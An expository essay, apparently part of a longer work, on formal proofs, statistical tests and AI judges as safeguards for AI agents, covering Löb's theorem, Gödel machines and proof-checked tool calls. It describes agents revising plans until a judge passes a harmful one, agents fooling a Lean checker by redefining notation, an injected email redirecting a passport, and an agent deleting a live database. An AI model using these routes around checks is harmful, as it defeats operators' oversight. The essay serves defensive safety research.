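Suppose an AI judge reviews an agent's plans and wrongly passes 1 harmful plan in 1,000. If the agent searches through 1,000 harmful plans and the judge's errors are independent, the chance that at least one passes is $1 - 0.999^{1{,}000}$, or about 63%. With 5,000 plans, it is over 99%. The agent may run such a search without intending harm, by revising a rejected plan until the judge accepts it.

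The judge's error rate is then a poor estimate of the risk that the accepted plan is harmful. If all the plans were harmful, the accepted one is too, but an operator who saw only that plan might put the risk at 1 in 1,000.

DNA databases raise a related problem. Investigators identified John Puckett by searching 338,000 profiles for a match to traces from a 1972 crime. An expert testified that his profile would occur by chance in about 1 in 1.1 million Caucasian men. The defence's expert, Bicka Barlow, multiplied that figure by the size of the database and got roughly a one-in-three chance that someone in it would match. Critics of this correction reply that testing other people doesn't make an innocent defendant any more likely to match. The search also rules those people out as suspects, which strengthens the case against the one who matches.

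That reply doesn't apply to an agent's plans. Somebody left the DNA, so ruling out one person makes the others more likely to be the source. But there may be no safe plan, so 999 rejections are a good reason to distrust the next submission. An operator who relies on a judge should therefore record the rejections and limit the number of attempts.

If the model and specification are right, no harmful plan has a valid proof, so a sound proof checker will reject all of them, even if the agent tries a billion plans. If the operator is 99.9% sure that the proof's assumptions hold for every plan the agent might try, the chance that a harmful plan passes is at most 1 in 1,000 for the whole search, compared with 63% for the judge.

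The advantage comes from shared errors, and a judge's errors can be shared too. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the judge has a blind spot for one kind of plan, and it otherwise catches every plan of that kind, searching 1,000 of them also carries a total risk of only 1 in 1,000. A reductionist can accept this, because the total probability of harm still determines the expected loss. But that probability has to be calculated for the whole search, which the judge's error rate on single plans doesn't account for.

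The case for proofs is much weaker when the search exploits errors in the model. A model can be accurate for everything a company normally does and wrong about an unusual combination of commands. As in the staging example, a harmful plan can then have a valid proof, and the checker will accept it every time. If such errors let through 1 harmful plan in 1,000, a search of 1,000 randomly chosen harmful plans again has a 63% chance of finding one that passes. An agent that learns why each plan failed may need far fewer attempts. Gaps in the specification have the same effect. If it forbids only data loss, a plan to publish every customer's records can pass.

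A proof at least shows which axioms it used, so an operator can test the doubtful ones, such as the one about staging, against the real system before anything runs.

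## Agents that act only on what they can prove

The strictest rule for when an agent may act requires it to prove first that the action achieves its goal. In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013), a draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied whether an agent that follows this rule could build an improved successor that also follows it, and so on for many generations. They called this tiling because the pattern repeats like tiles on a floor. Their agents are mathematical idealisations, but the question matters for any agent that can edit its own safeguards.

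### The criterion of action

Let $T$ be the formal system, a set of axioms and rules of inference, in which the agent writes its proofs. Let $G$ mean that the agent achieves its goal, and $\varnothing$ that nothing of importance happens. The agent may take action $a$ only if

$$T \vdash a \rightarrow (G \lor \varnothing),$$

where $\vdash$ means "proves". The default action is to do nothing, and the setup requires that doing nothing really does lead to $\varnothing$.

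In Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's example, an agent can write numbers into two registers, or slots in a computer's memory. It earns 20 dollars for writing the right pair, loses 1,000 dollars for writing any other pair, and gets nothing for leaving the registers alone. Suppose, for example, that the right pair is the two prime factors of 8,633. The agent may write 89 and 97 once it proves that they are prime and multiply to 8,633. If it finds no proof, it leaves the registers alone, missing out on the 20 dollars but avoiding the 1,000-dollar loss.

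That safety depends on what happens when the agent does nothing, as well as on the proof. If leaving the registers alone also cost 1,000 dollars, an agent without a proof would do better to guess.

Requiring proof also makes an agent pass up actions worth taking. By the expected-loss rule, an agent should write a pair when its chance of being wrong is below 20/1,020, or 1 in 51. At 99% confidence, writing is worth 9.80 dollars on average, which the proof-only agent gives up. The proof criterion also doesn't rank the actions that pass. If $G$ is "earn at least 20 dollars", an action that provably earns 20 dollars counts the same as one that provably earns 2,000.

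### Why a parent can't vouch for its successor

Suppose the agent wants to build a successor that uses the same system $T$ and let it fill in the registers. Building a successor is an action too, so the parent needs a proof that it leads to $G$ or $\varnothing$. It can't get this proof by working out which pair the successor will write, because then it wouldn't need a successor. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, call this the Vingean principle: a tiling result must allow for a parent that can't predict its successor's actions. The parent has to argue in general terms:

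1. The successor writes a pair only after finding a proof in $T$ that the pair is right.
2. Whatever $T$ proves about a pair is true.
3. Therefore any pair the successor writes is right.

The parent can establish the first line by reading the successor's code. The trouble is the second line. Write $\square\varphi$ for "$T$ proves $\varphi$". The parent, which also reasons in $T$, needs to prove $\square\varphi \rightarrow \varphi$ for every statement $\varphi$ of the form "this pair is right". Löb's theorem, which the logician Martin Löb published in 1955, makes that impossible. For any system $T$ that includes ordinary arithmetic,

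$$\text{if } T \vdash \square\varphi \rightarrow \varphi, \text{ then } T \vdash \varphi.$$

$T$ can prove "if $T$ proves this statement, then it is true" only for statements that it can prove anyway. For example, $T$ can prove by multiplication that the pair 3 and 5 is wrong. If $T$ could also prove "if $T$ proves that this pair is right, then it is right," then by Löb's theorem it would prove that the pair is right, and $T$ would contradict itself. A contradictory system proves everything, so the agent could then write any pair and lose 1,000 dollars.

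The proof of the theorem uses a sentence $L$ that refers to its own provability. For any $\varphi$, we can construct $L$ so that $T$ proves $L \leftrightarrow (\square L \rightarrow \varphi)$.

- Suppose $T$ proves $L$. Then it proves $\square L \rightarrow \varphi$. It can also verify its own proof of $L$, so it proves $\square L$, and therefore $\varphi$.
- $T$ can carry out this reasoning itself, so it proves $\square L \rightarrow \square\varphi$.
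- Now assume that $T$ proves $\square\varphi \rightarrow \varphi$. Combining the two gives $\square L \rightarrow \varphi$, which is equivalent to $L$.
- So $T$ has proved $L$, and by the first step it proves $\varphi$.

There is a way around the theorem in the register example. The parent can prove that the successor multiplies the two numbers and tests that they are prime before writing them. $T$ can prove that these procedures give correct answers, so the parent never has to vouch for $T$ as a whole. But this restricts the successor to checks that the parent already understands. A successor that may act on any valid proof, including kinds the parent has never considered, needs the second line in full. (Proof checks on deployed agents avoid the problem because people choose the checker and keep it fixed.)

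### Trust that runs out

A parent could use a stronger system than its successor. Let $T+1$ be $T$ with added axioms stating that whatever $T$ proves is true, and let $T+100$ be the result of repeating this step 100 times. A parent that reasons in $T+1$ can approve a successor that reasons in $T$. But if the first agent uses $T+100$, its hundredth successor reasons in $T$ and can't approve another like itself. Starting from an infinite level doesn't help, because any descending sequence of levels still reaches the bottom after finitely many steps.

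Each generation can also prove less mathematics than the one before. In the hydra game, a player cuts heads off a branching monster that grows new ones after each cut. Ordinary arithmetic can prove that the player wins against a hydra of any particular height, but it can't prove the general statement that the player always wins. That statement becomes provable once we add the assumption that whatever ordinary arithmetic proves is true.

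One possible repair uses a self-referential rule that ends up permitting every action, even unsafe ones. The rule permits an action if it is safe, or if $T$ proves that this same rule permits it. $T$ can therefore prove that if "the rule permits this action" is provable in $T$, then the rule permits the action. By Löb's theorem, $T$ then proves that the rule permits the action, whatever the action is, so the second condition is always met.

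Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found two constructions that avoid the descent. The first uses an infinite series of systems, each of which trusts the next provided that a certain number doesn't encode a contradiction in standard set theory. If set theory is consistent, as mathematicians believe, the condition always holds and each system in the series trusts the next. But the agent's own system proves that the condition fails for some number, so the agent believes that set theory is inconsistent. The second construction adds an unknown number $k$. If the successor proves an action safe for $k$ steps, the parent can conclude that it is safe for $k-1$. Since $k$ can be arbitrarily large, the chain can be arbitrarily long, but it is unclear what believing in $k$ would mean for an agent. These constructions show that Löb's theorem doesn't rule out tiling altogether, but neither gives an agent beliefs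 that a designer would want.

### The Gödel machine

Ten years earlier, Jürgen Schmidhuber's *Gödel Machines* (2003) had applied a proof-only rule to one kind of action, an agent's changes to its own code. A Gödel machine starts with an ordinary program for its task and a second program that searches for proofs. The machine's axioms describe its hardware, its rewards, whatever its designers know about the environment, and its own initial code. The searcher generates candidate rewrites, each with an attempted proof, until it proves that making one of them now gives higher expected utility than leaving the code as it is. The machine then makes that rewrite, which may replace any part of the code, including the proof searcher. Until it finds such a proof, it keeps running the old code.

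Leaving the code as it is means continuing to search, which might turn up a better rewrite later. To prove the target theorem, the searcher must therefore show that switching now is better than waiting, so the machine doesn't simply adopt the first small improvement. Schmidhuber concludes that every rewrite is globally optimal, relative to the axioms and the initial search strategy.

The machine proves a statement about an expected value, so if the axioms imply that a gamble is favourable on average, the machine may take it even though it could end in disaster. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's criterion would forbid that gamble unless the agent could prove that it leads to the goal or to nothing.

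Schmidhuber accepts that the machine must ignore every improvement it can't prove, whether because its axioms are too weak or the proof would take too long. In some artificially constructed environments, it would never change. He adds that if no proof of a rewrite's usefulness exists, "then humans cannot do much either". That reply is weak, because engineers adopt unproved improvements all the time after trying them and measuring the results. Löb's theorem also makes some useful rewrites harder to justify. The machine may be able to prove that a faster routine produces the same outputs as the old one. But if a new proof searcher is valuable because of theorems the old one can't foresee, the machine has to justify relying on those theorems before they are found.

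### Trusting a successor to a degree

The obstacle arises because the parent needs certainty. A sound system $T$ can't prove that all its proofs are reliable, but it can't refute this either, so an agent can consistently be 99.9% confident of it. Suppose the parent expects the successor to find a proof and write a pair. Building the successor is then worth at least $0.999 \times 20 - 0.001 \times 1{,}000 = 18.98$ dollars, so the parent can go ahead. The risk from $T$ doesn't grow over a thousand generations that all use $T$, because they share this one doubt, but the risk of a programming error does grow, because each successor could introduce a new one.

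Demski and colleagues credit Stuart Armstrong with observing in 2013 that Löb's theorem doesn't carry over to probabilistic reasoning, though Armstrong proved no tiling result from it. In *seeking collaborators*, a description of the project, Demski gives several reasons for losing interest in the proof-based approach. Demski thinks that results about probabilistic agents look strong enough and need constructions that look less suspicious, and that maximising expected value better describes how agents behave. Demski would also rather prove safety properties of a whole system than prove a safety condition for every action. This would include proving that the properties survive self-modification and examining what happens when the assumptions aren't quite true.

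The 2025 theorems concern agents that follow updateless decision theory. Such an agent does what it would have wanted to commit to before learning its situation. For example, someone who can predict the agent perfectly tosses a fair coin. They ask the agent for 10 dollars if the coin lands heads, and on tails they give it 100 dollars if it would have paid on heads. Before the toss, committing to pay is worth 45 dollars on average. An agent that considers only its present situation will refuse once the coin lands heads, so beforehand it would want to rewrite itself into an agent that pays. An updateless agent already pays on heads, so it has no reason to rewrite itself.

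Demski and colleagues call an architecture tiling if the agent never strictly prefers a self-modifying action. Their easiest theorem covers an agent that chooses its whole policy, meaning what to do in every situation, in one calculation. It assumes that reward depends only on outward behaviour. For any policy that includes self-modification, there is then a policy without it that produces the same behaviour and reward, so the agent has nothing to gain by modifying itself. But because this agent has already planned everything, the theorem doesn't cover trust in a successor whose actions the agent can't predict.

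A more realistic agent chooses one action at a time, and it can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose it has to press a button twice, without remembering the first press. It earns 10 dollars for green both times, 5 for red both times and nothing for a mixture. If it expects its other self to press red, it presses red too, and it would benefit from a modification that forced green. The main theorem for this agent rests on five assumptions:

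- Each self-modification fixes the agent's response to exactly one other situation and can't trigger further modifications.
- Forcing a response is worth the same as already having it.
- The agent expects its own choice procedure to do at least as well as the best action it could name.
- The best response in one situation stays best when the agent also chooses well in the other, which rules out the button problem.
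- The agent knows which rule it will use to choose, though not what it will choose.

The paper compares the third assumption to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what the move is, which it describes as almost a violation of the Vingean principle. The follow-up *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* replaces this assumption with an error that fades, on average, as the agent learns. This requires either further conditions on how the agent's choices interact or a commitment to keep exploring.

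Demski and colleagues acknowledge that the theorems are sketches. The theorems are about stability rather than safety, because the agent judges each modification by its own beliefs and goals. If it wrongly believes that staging and production never share a volume, the theorems give it no reason to correct the mistake, and if its goals are harmful, it will not want to change them.

### The Statistical Gödel Machine

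*SGM* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) keeps the outline of the Gödel machine but replaces the proof with an experiment. A proposer suggests a change, such as a new training setting for an image classifier. The system tests the old and new versions in matched pairs, for instance with the same random seeds. A screening test that takes little compute discards unpromising changes. The rest go through a confirmation test on fresh data, and the system adopts a change only if the evidence of improvement is strong enough.

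The confirmation test in the simulations works like a bet. The system starts with one unit of imaginary money and multiplies it by 1.2 each time the new version wins a paired comparison and by 0.8 each time it loses. If the new version is no better than the old, the expected amount never rises above one unit, so the chance of ever reaching 20 units is at most 1 in 20. Accepting a change at 20 units therefore limits the risk of a false acceptance to 5%.

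A 5% risk per test isn't enough for a machine that keeps changing itself, because bad changes persist and the risks add up. Wu and colleagues set a budget for the whole run and allow the $k$-th confirmation test a risk of

$$\alpha_k = \frac{0.05}{k(k+1)}.$$

These risks add up to 0.05 however long the run lasts, so the chance of ever accepting a change that isn't an improvement is at most 5%. The price is that later changes need much stronger evidence. Suppose a new version wins 55% of its comparisons, and each confirmation test may use at most 512 of them:

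| Confirmation test | Money needed to accept | Chance that the betting test accepts | Highest chance for any test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% risk, no lifetime budget | 20 | 28.7% | 73.3% |
| 1st under the budget | 40 | 23.6% | 62.0% |
| 2nd | 120 | 15.1% | 44.8% |
| 10th | 2,200 | 4.6% | 14.6% |
| 40th | 32,800 | 1.0% | 4.0% |

A better test would help a lot, but by the fortieth attempt even the best one would reject this improvement 96% of the time.

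Wu and colleagues also prove that, under a fixed lifetime budget and a fixed cap on such win-or-lose comparisons, the machine will almost surely accept only finitely many changes, even if it runs forever. As in the descent from $T+100$, a fixed supply of trust runs out, but here letting later tests run longer is an easy remedy. With another test from the paper, described below, a change with an observed average gain of 0.1 on a scale from −1 to 1 passes after about 740 pairs at the first attempt, 1,540 at the tenth and 3,360 at the thousandth.

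### How well it worked

In one experiment, the machine adjusted a numerical integration program. When it adopted changes after screening alone, 76.5% of runs at one accuracy setting included a harmful change. When it also required a confirmation test, none did, whether or not the tests shared a lifetime budget.

A simulation shows the effect of the budget itself by comparing it with a rule that allows each test a 5% risk and has no overall limit. The simulation has 2,000 runs of 40 rounds in each setting.

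| | Separate tests | Lifetime budget |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that accepted a useless or harmful change (large gains available) | 3.95% | 0.15% |
| Final performance, large gains available | 1.30 | 1.25 |
| Final performance, only small gains available | 0.121 | 0.031 |

Almost all the changes wrongly accepted under separate tests were useless rather than harmful. When large gains were available, a harmful change was accepted in only 1 run in 2,000. The error budget therefore prevented very little harm in this simulation, and when only small gains were available, it reduced the improvement by three quarters. A standard rule for allocating an error budget gave identical results, so the protection comes from familiar statistical methods. The budget would matter more where harmful changes are common and hard to detect.

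The results on real learning systems are weaker than first reported. The original version of the paper reported a certified gain of 5.51 percentage points on CIFAR-100, a standard image-recognition benchmark, and certified gains on the simpler CIFAR-10 and a simulated lunar lander. A 2026 revision gives the CIFAR-100 gain as 1.54 points when the pairs are properly matched, and no longer counts the other two gains as certified.

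In the CIFAR-10 case, the improvement was almost certainly real. Average accuracy rose from 85.5% to 87.9% over 25 pairs, and repeated runs of each version differed by well under a percentage point. But the test must allow for differences of up to 100 points in either direction, and with so few pairs its lower bound on the gain was about −80 points. A rule requiring this certificate would therefore have blocked the change.

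### What a test leaves out

The other test, based on Hoeffding's inequality, shows why large losses are so hard to cover. It accepts a change if

$$\bar{\Delta} - (b-a)\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\alpha)}{2n}} > 0,$$

where $\bar{\Delta}$ is the average gain over $n$ pairs, every possible difference lies between $a$ and $b$, and $\alpha$ is the permitted risk. A smaller $\alpha$ is cheap, because it enters only through a logarithm. A wider range is expensive, because the number of pairs grows with its square.

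A change might make an agent slightly better at routine work but cause it to destroy a live database once in 10,000 runs. There is a 93% chance that this disaster would never occur in the 740 pairs needed to certify the change's average gain. If the score runs only from −1 to 1, a lost database also counts as no worse than an ordinary failure. In the running example the loss is 10,000 times the gain, and widening the range to include it raises the number of pairs needed from 740 to more than 18 billion. An operator would do better to count disasters directly, though ruling out a rate this high still takes about 30,000 disaster-free trials. A proof that no permitted command deletes live data would cover every case, including the rare one, as long as the world model is right.

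Testing, by contrast, can expose a false axiom like the one about staging. A trial deletion on a realistic copy of Railway's system would fail the first time, because the result depends on what the system does rather than how it is described.

The statistical guarantee assumes that the comparisons are independent and represent the conditions the agent will later face, and that the proposer fixes its change before seeing the confirmation cases. If conditions drift, a certificate can become invalid, because a change that helped with last month's workload may do harm with this month's. The paper's original version is therefore wrong in general to suggest that certificates stay valid under drift and merely become conservative.

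Wu and colleagues also avoid the Löbian obstacle by keeping the gate, the part that runs the tests, out of the machine's reach. A commenter on Demski's post favours research on this kind of arrangement, in which one level of the system stays fixed while the rest becomes more capable. Demski is less optimistic, because nobody knows how to make sure that a trained system doesn't contain inner agents with their own views about self-improvement. It is therefore important for operators to enforce the fixed gate from outside, as with any other requirement an agent might get around.

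The statistical approach also requires trials that can fail without lasting damage. A developer can train an image classifier 30 times and discard the failures, but an agent can't delete the same live volume 740 times to find out whether it should be deleted. The agent can practice on copies, but the operator then has to assume that the copies behave like the live system, and that assumption could be wrong, just as an axiom in a proof could be.

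## A machine-checked proof before each tool call

Löb's theorem causes trouble when an agent has to vouch for a successor's future proofs. Proving that one action is safe requires much less, and the agent can submit the proof to a fixed checker it can't alter. The idea comes from proof-carrying code, which the computer scientist George Necula introduced in 1997. The recipient of a program states a safety policy, such as which parts of memory the program may touch. The author supplies a proof that the program obeys the policy, and the recipient checks the proof before running the program, so the recipient doesn't have to trust the author or even know who it is.

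Requiring a machine-checked proof before each tool call is practical because checking a proof is usually far easier than finding one. Factoring 8,633 takes a search, but confirming that 89 × 97 = 8,633 takes one multiplication. In Lean, a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check, a small program called the kernel confirms that every step follows the rules. Freer and Subramanian (2026), in *Lean*, describe this design as a small trusted kernel that checks untrusted proofs. The hard work of finding a proof can be left to an untrusted system because only the kernel's checking has to be correct.

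### What the agent has to prove

Ciliberto and colleagues apply this division of labour to an agent's tool calls, such as requests to send an email or make a payment. Two parties, for instance a client and a company whose agent it hires, sign a contract in a formal language. Its clauses must hold at every moment, including halfway through a call. The contract also sets a goal, whose proof releases the payment, and specifies what happens if the agent misses the deadline. The agent runs inside a sealed environment called the Airlock, which holds whatever the contract protects, such as money or documents.

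The Airlock itself works out what the agent must prove for each call. It uses:

- the clauses $C$, which divide the possible states of the records into compliant ones and breaches;
- a model $D$ of the tool, where $D(i,s,s')$ means that a call with input $i$, starting from state $s$, may pass through state $s'$;
- the view, which is the part of the current state that the agent can see.

For every compliant state $s$ that fits the view, the agent must prove

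$$\exists s'\, D(i,s,s') \quad \text{and} \quad \forall s'\,\bigl(D(i,s,s') \rightarrow C(s')\bigr).$$

The first half requires the model to cover this call, and the second requires the clauses to hold in every state the call might pass through. Without the first half, a call missing from the model would pass automatically, because "every listed outcome is safe" is true when no outcomes are listed.

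An agent that can't see everything has to prove that its action is allowed in every state consistent with what it can see. Suppose a clause forbids deleting the last copy of live data, and the agent in the running example can see only that the volume's name contains "staging". The volume could still hold the only live copy, so no proof exists. To rule that out, the agent first has to look up which services use the volume.

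### The travel contract

In the paper's main example, a family's agent hires a travel agency's agent to arrange a three-night trip and obtain a visa. The contract has three clauses:

- spending commitments, including fees, never exceed 2,000 euros;
- the passport goes only to the designated consulate;
- every booked hotel has a recorded rating of at least 7 out of 10.

The Airlock holds the passport and the agency's fee of 300 euros. It pays the fee once the agent proves that it has booked all three nights and obtained the visa. If the consulate refuses the visa or 30 days pass, the family gets the 300 euros back. A formula can't define a good hotel, so the parties choose a language model and a prompt in advance and accept the model's rating as the truth.

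The agent first tries to book Hotel Belvedere, which pays the agency a commission. The hotel has no rating, so a successful booking would break the third clause. The statement the agent has to prove is therefore false, and the Airlock rejects the call without any information about the commission. The agent then asks for a rating and gets a 5. It asks again and gets the same 5, because the Airlock records the first answer and reuses it.

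Hotel Aurora gets an 8, and the agent asks to book it for the first night at up to 900 euros. In a simple model of the booking tool, either the booking fails and the records stay the same, or it succeeds and commits 900 euros. If it fails, the clauses still hold because they held before. If it succeeds, they hold because 900 is below 2,000, 8 is above 7, and the passport hasn't moved. This completes the proof, and Lean's built-in automation can handle this kind of reasoning. The Airlock accepts the proof and makes the booking.

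Later, an email tells the agent to send the passport to an unfamiliar address. The agent tries to comply, but the Airlock rejects the call because the address isn't on the approved list.

A simpler safeguard would cap each night at 600 euros, which also keeps the total below 2,000. It would have blocked the 900-euro Aurora booking, even though two more nights at 500 would have brought the total to only 1,900. Ciliberto and colleagues prove that no rule using the same view and the same models can safely allow more calls than theirs. Calls can still fail the check because the agent sees too little, the model is too conservative, or nobody finds the proof.

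The proofs guarantee that the agent never breaks a clause, but it can still fail to finish the job. The clauses let it spend unevenly, so it could book two nights at 900 euros each and have only 200 left for the third. If no decent hotel is that cheap, the agency loses its fee and the family is stuck with 1,800 euros of bookings for an incomplete trip.

### While the agent looks for a proof

Prices change and emails arrive while the agent is working on its proof, so a view from a minute ago may be out of date. The Airlock therefore runs a control routine repeatedly between calls. Each request specifies which view it relies on and how many control steps it allows, and the proof must cover every state those steps could produce. If the proof comes too late, the request expires.

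The control routine also carries out the default action when no call is ready. Waiting is often harmless, but it isn't when a company has given an agent a budget of $B$ dollars for cloud computing. A clause that merely kept the bill $b$ below $B$ would fail, because jobs keep costing money while they shut down. If they cost $r$ dollars an hour and take $h$ hours to stop, the clause has to be

$$b + rh \le B.$$

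Suppose the budget is 1,000 dollars, the jobs cost 60 dollars an hour, and shutting them down takes half an hour. The Airlock then has to reserve 30 dollars for the shutdown. If the control routine waits ten minutes between checks, the Airlock has to reserve another 10 dollars, so the routine stops the jobs once the bill passes 960 dollars. The agent can't spend the reserve, because it must prove that each tool call preserves the clause.

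### From the records to the world

The main theorem is proved by induction. The contract starts only in a compliant state. Somebody proves once, before the start, that the control routine keeps it compliant, and each call comes with a proof that the call does too. The clauses therefore hold throughout, whatever requests the agent makes. The proof does not depend on the agent's goals or abilities, so it applies equally to a careless agent, a hijacked one and one that secretly works for someone else.

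So far this is a result about records. The family cares about what the hotels actually charge and who actually has the passport, and six further conditions connect the two:

| Assumption | What has to be true | Who can answer for it |
|---|---|---|
| Sound checking | Every proof the checker accepts really establishes its statement | The checker's developers |
| Coverage | Each tool's model includes every state that can occur during a call | Whoever writes the tool and its model |
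| Start and control | The contract starts in a compliant state, and the control routine preserves compliance | Whoever writes the control routine and proves it correct |
| Execution integrity | The Airlock runs exactly the call that the agent proved safe, and runs it once | The Airlock's provider |
| Fidelity | The records describe the world correctly | The tool's developers, the payment provider, the booking service and the hotel |
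| Adequacy | If the records are correct and the clauses hold, the family has the protection it wanted | The family and the agency |

Ciliberto and colleagues leave the exact division of responsibility to each contract. They suggest that the parties record, for every condition, whether somebody has proved it, somebody has promised to maintain it, tests or monitoring reduce the risk, or everyone has knowingly accepted the risk. The last column gives a natural division for the trip.

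Fidelity depends on the most people. For payments, the Airlock writes each payment's limit into a ledger before it sends the instruction, because the payment provider may charge the account before any acknowledgement comes back. For each payment, this gives

$$\text{amount charged} \le \text{limit issued} \le \text{amount recorded}.$$

A proof about the Airlock's code can establish that the recorded amounts add up to no more than 2,000 euros. The charges will then stay within 2,000 euros too, provided they don't exceed the recorded amounts. That depends on the payment provider enforcing its limits, which no proof about the Airlock can guarantee.

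To make the result hold for every agent, the paper requires isolation, which means the agent can affect the protected system only through the Airlock. An agent that finds a stray access token, as at PocketOS, can change the system without changing the records. The records are then wrong, and proofs based on them no longer protect the system. The Airlock's provider is responsible for isolation.

The paper cites a case in which agents got past a Lean submission system by redefining notation, which can replace the intended statement with a trivially true one. The Airlock therefore builds the statement itself from the agreed definitions. The kernel may also have bugs, so several groups have written independent ones. According to the developers' presentation, Lean (2026), a disagreement between kernels exposes bugs that neither would reveal alone. If the Airlock requires several kernels to accept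 each proof, one sound kernel is enough to stop a false proof.

### The gap between the specification and the intention

Ciliberto and colleagues back their theorems with a Lean formalisation, but they don't report any trials with working agents or measure how much work it takes to find proofs. No general procedure can settle every statement that a contract might generate, and a proof may exist but take too long to find. When a harmless call fails for either reason, it counts as a false block. The researchers expect developers to package each tool with its model and some ready-made proofs, so that most calls reduce to routine arithmetic. They also want future trials to count rejected calls alongside violations.

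The other open question is whether contracts capture what people mean. A contract might require a flight and a hotel without requiring the dates to match. The family could then end up with a useless trip even though every call carried a valid proof. The paper suggests using AI systems to draft the clauses, explain them in ordinary language and look for absurd trips that would satisfy them. This seems sensible, because people may not think to require matching dates until they see such a trip, but the paper doesn't test it.

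Capable agents make the problem worse, because an agent trying to get the most out of a contract will look for gaps between the contract's wording and its purpose. The travel agency could steer the family towards hotels whose photos and descriptions get high scores from the rating model. The 8 out of 10 would then be worthless, even though the proof was valid.

*Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (Koomullil, 2026) uses Lean to check written conditions before and after each step an agent takes. In a test on a simulated file system, these checks blocked 67% of the injected unsafe actions, while a list of forbidden command patterns blocked 28%. The Lean checks also allowed every destructive action that was in fact harmless. They fell short of the 95% target because about a third of the unsafe actions didn't break any written condition. The log showed which conditions needed extending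 to catch those actions.

Koomullil says the certificates prove only that a stated specification holds given the system's inputs, some of which come from language models. The certificates do not prove that those inputs are true. By comparison, a proof in the Airlock covers every outcome that the tool's model allows, including those that depend on facts hidden from the agent.

*Provably Secure Agent Guardrail* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes ePCA, a system in which the agent translates its intended action into logical formulas and an automatic solver checks whether the action would break any of a fixed set of axioms. The agent doesn't have to supply a proof. The core computation takes 0.44 milliseconds on average. In a small test with two scenarios, a series of financial transfers and an attempt to smuggle data out of a company, no attack succeeded and the system blocked nothing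 harmless.

ePCA proves that the translated action is consistent with the axioms. If the translation describes a live volume as a disposable copy, the solver correctly checks a different action from the one the agent is about to take. ePCA's formal model also assigns each action exactly one outcome in each state, so a hotel that may or may not confirm a booking would need extra modelling. An agent using ePCA doesn't have to find a proof, but the axioms must be simple enough for a solver to decide. The Airlock can enforce a more complicated clause whenever the agent proves that its call preserves the clause.

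*Agenra* (2026) presents a language for stating what an agent may do and verifies the language's core in Lean. It too lists tool descriptions and tools' hidden effects among the things its proofs don't cover.

### Guaranteed safe AI

The Airlock is a small-scale case of guaranteed safe AI, a broader proposal that Dalrymple and colleagues set out in 2024. A verifier stands between a powerful AI system and the world, and lets an output through only if it meets a specification according to a world model. In the travel contract, the tool models make up the world model and the clauses are the specification. The hope is to do the same for power grids, supply chains and laboratories, with AI systems that people could no longer safely deal with directly.

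Andrew Dickson, a critic of the proposal, thinks the physical world is too complicated for such proofs. Any proof would concern what he calls "severely simplified, approximate and uncertain representations" of it. His example is the Perseverance mission to Mars. Engineers could guarantee that the lander's software was free of certain bugs, but nobody proved that the spacecraft would land, or that a faulty transistor wouldn't stop the computer. Dickson also doubts that anyone could collect enough data about the starting conditions, or show that the actual machine matches the one in the proof.

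*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, by one of the proposal's co-authors, answers these objections mainly by arguing that a world model can be vague as long as it is never wrong. For example, a model that only shows that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees, without predicting its exact value, may be enough to prove that nothing melts. Such a model doesn't need complete data about the starting conditions. The guarantee can also be a bound on a probability, such as at most a 1% chance that a component gets too hot.

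The co-author would add a monitor that compares the model's predictions with what happens. If they disagree, a simpler and more cautious controller takes over. The verifier then only has to prove, a couple of steps ahead, that the backup could still bring things under control, rather than prove that the advanced system will be safe forever.

Even a vague model has to be true, however, and ruling out 51 degrees requires knowing everything that could heat the component. Meeting that requirement is harder for some subjects than others. It is fairly easy for storage volumes, because the model can treat every volume as live until a lookup shows otherwise. That would have stopped the PocketOS deletion, though it would also have meant some extra lookups and a few false blocks. A monitor may help with a power grid, which can drift out of its normal range slowly enough for a backup to step in. It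 would have been much less useful for PocketOS, because the database was gone nine seconds after the agent sent its request.

The two sides disagree most about biology. The co-author suggests that checking each of a virus's proteins against each protein on the surface of human cells, and rejecting the virus if any pair might let it in, would be enough to guarantee that it can't infect people, without simulating a whole body. This would also reject some useful gene therapies, which the co-author accepts. In a talk called *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds says that proposals in this area would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Biologists don't know what much of human RNA does, and the calculations would involve quantum chemistry.

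Hatfield-Dodds has the stronger case on present knowledge. Checking every pair of proteins is a safe shortcut only if infection always works through such pairs and the calculation never misses one, and nobody can yet establish either condition. The co-author concedes that the full scheme is beyond current capabilities.

The co-author also concedes that the approach doesn't suit problems that depend on what particular individuals do, and doesn't expect it to produce safe chatbots. It suits fields that scientists understand well and where small disturbances don't grow into large ones. The specification would list states that the system must never enter, which is easier than describing everything people want. This helps with a rule like "never delete the last copy", but less with a persuasive email, where nobody can say precisely which states to forbid.

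Most of Dickson's examples involve physical machinery or people, while an agent that books hotels or manages files deals mainly with other software. The strongest version of guaranteed safe AI may well be unachievable, but much of what today's agents do is easier to prove safe.

### Cheaper proofs

For decades, the main obstacle to formal proofs about software was that experts had to write them by hand. In the year or so before the co-author's reply appeared, AI systems went from solving 26% of miniF2F, a set of mathematics competition problems in formal language, to solving 63%. They have since moved on to research mathematics. Proving that a 900-euro booking fits a 2,000-euro budget is trivial by comparison, and an ordinary agent may soon be able to prove that its actions comply with even quite elaborate contracts.

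*The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) describes AI coding agents that write security software together with the annotations a prover needs. The prover checks whether the code meets its specification for all inputs. If it can't confirm this, it returns an error, often with a counterexample, and the agent tries again. The method never relies on the agent being correct, so a confident but wrong agent only delays the work.

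The same project also tests its software against established programs such as OpenSSL. Only these tests check whether the software can communicate with other programs, because a program can match its own specification and still implement the shared protocol incorrectly. A theorem in Lean's presentation shows how much a correct theorem can leave out. It states that compressing data and then decompressing it returns the original. A program that never made a file smaller would satisfy that theorem, and so would one whose files no other program could open.

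Finding proofs faster removes one cause of false blocks, but it doesn't correct a false model. It could even make a false model more dangerous, because the agent can try more plans and come across one that the model wrongly allows.

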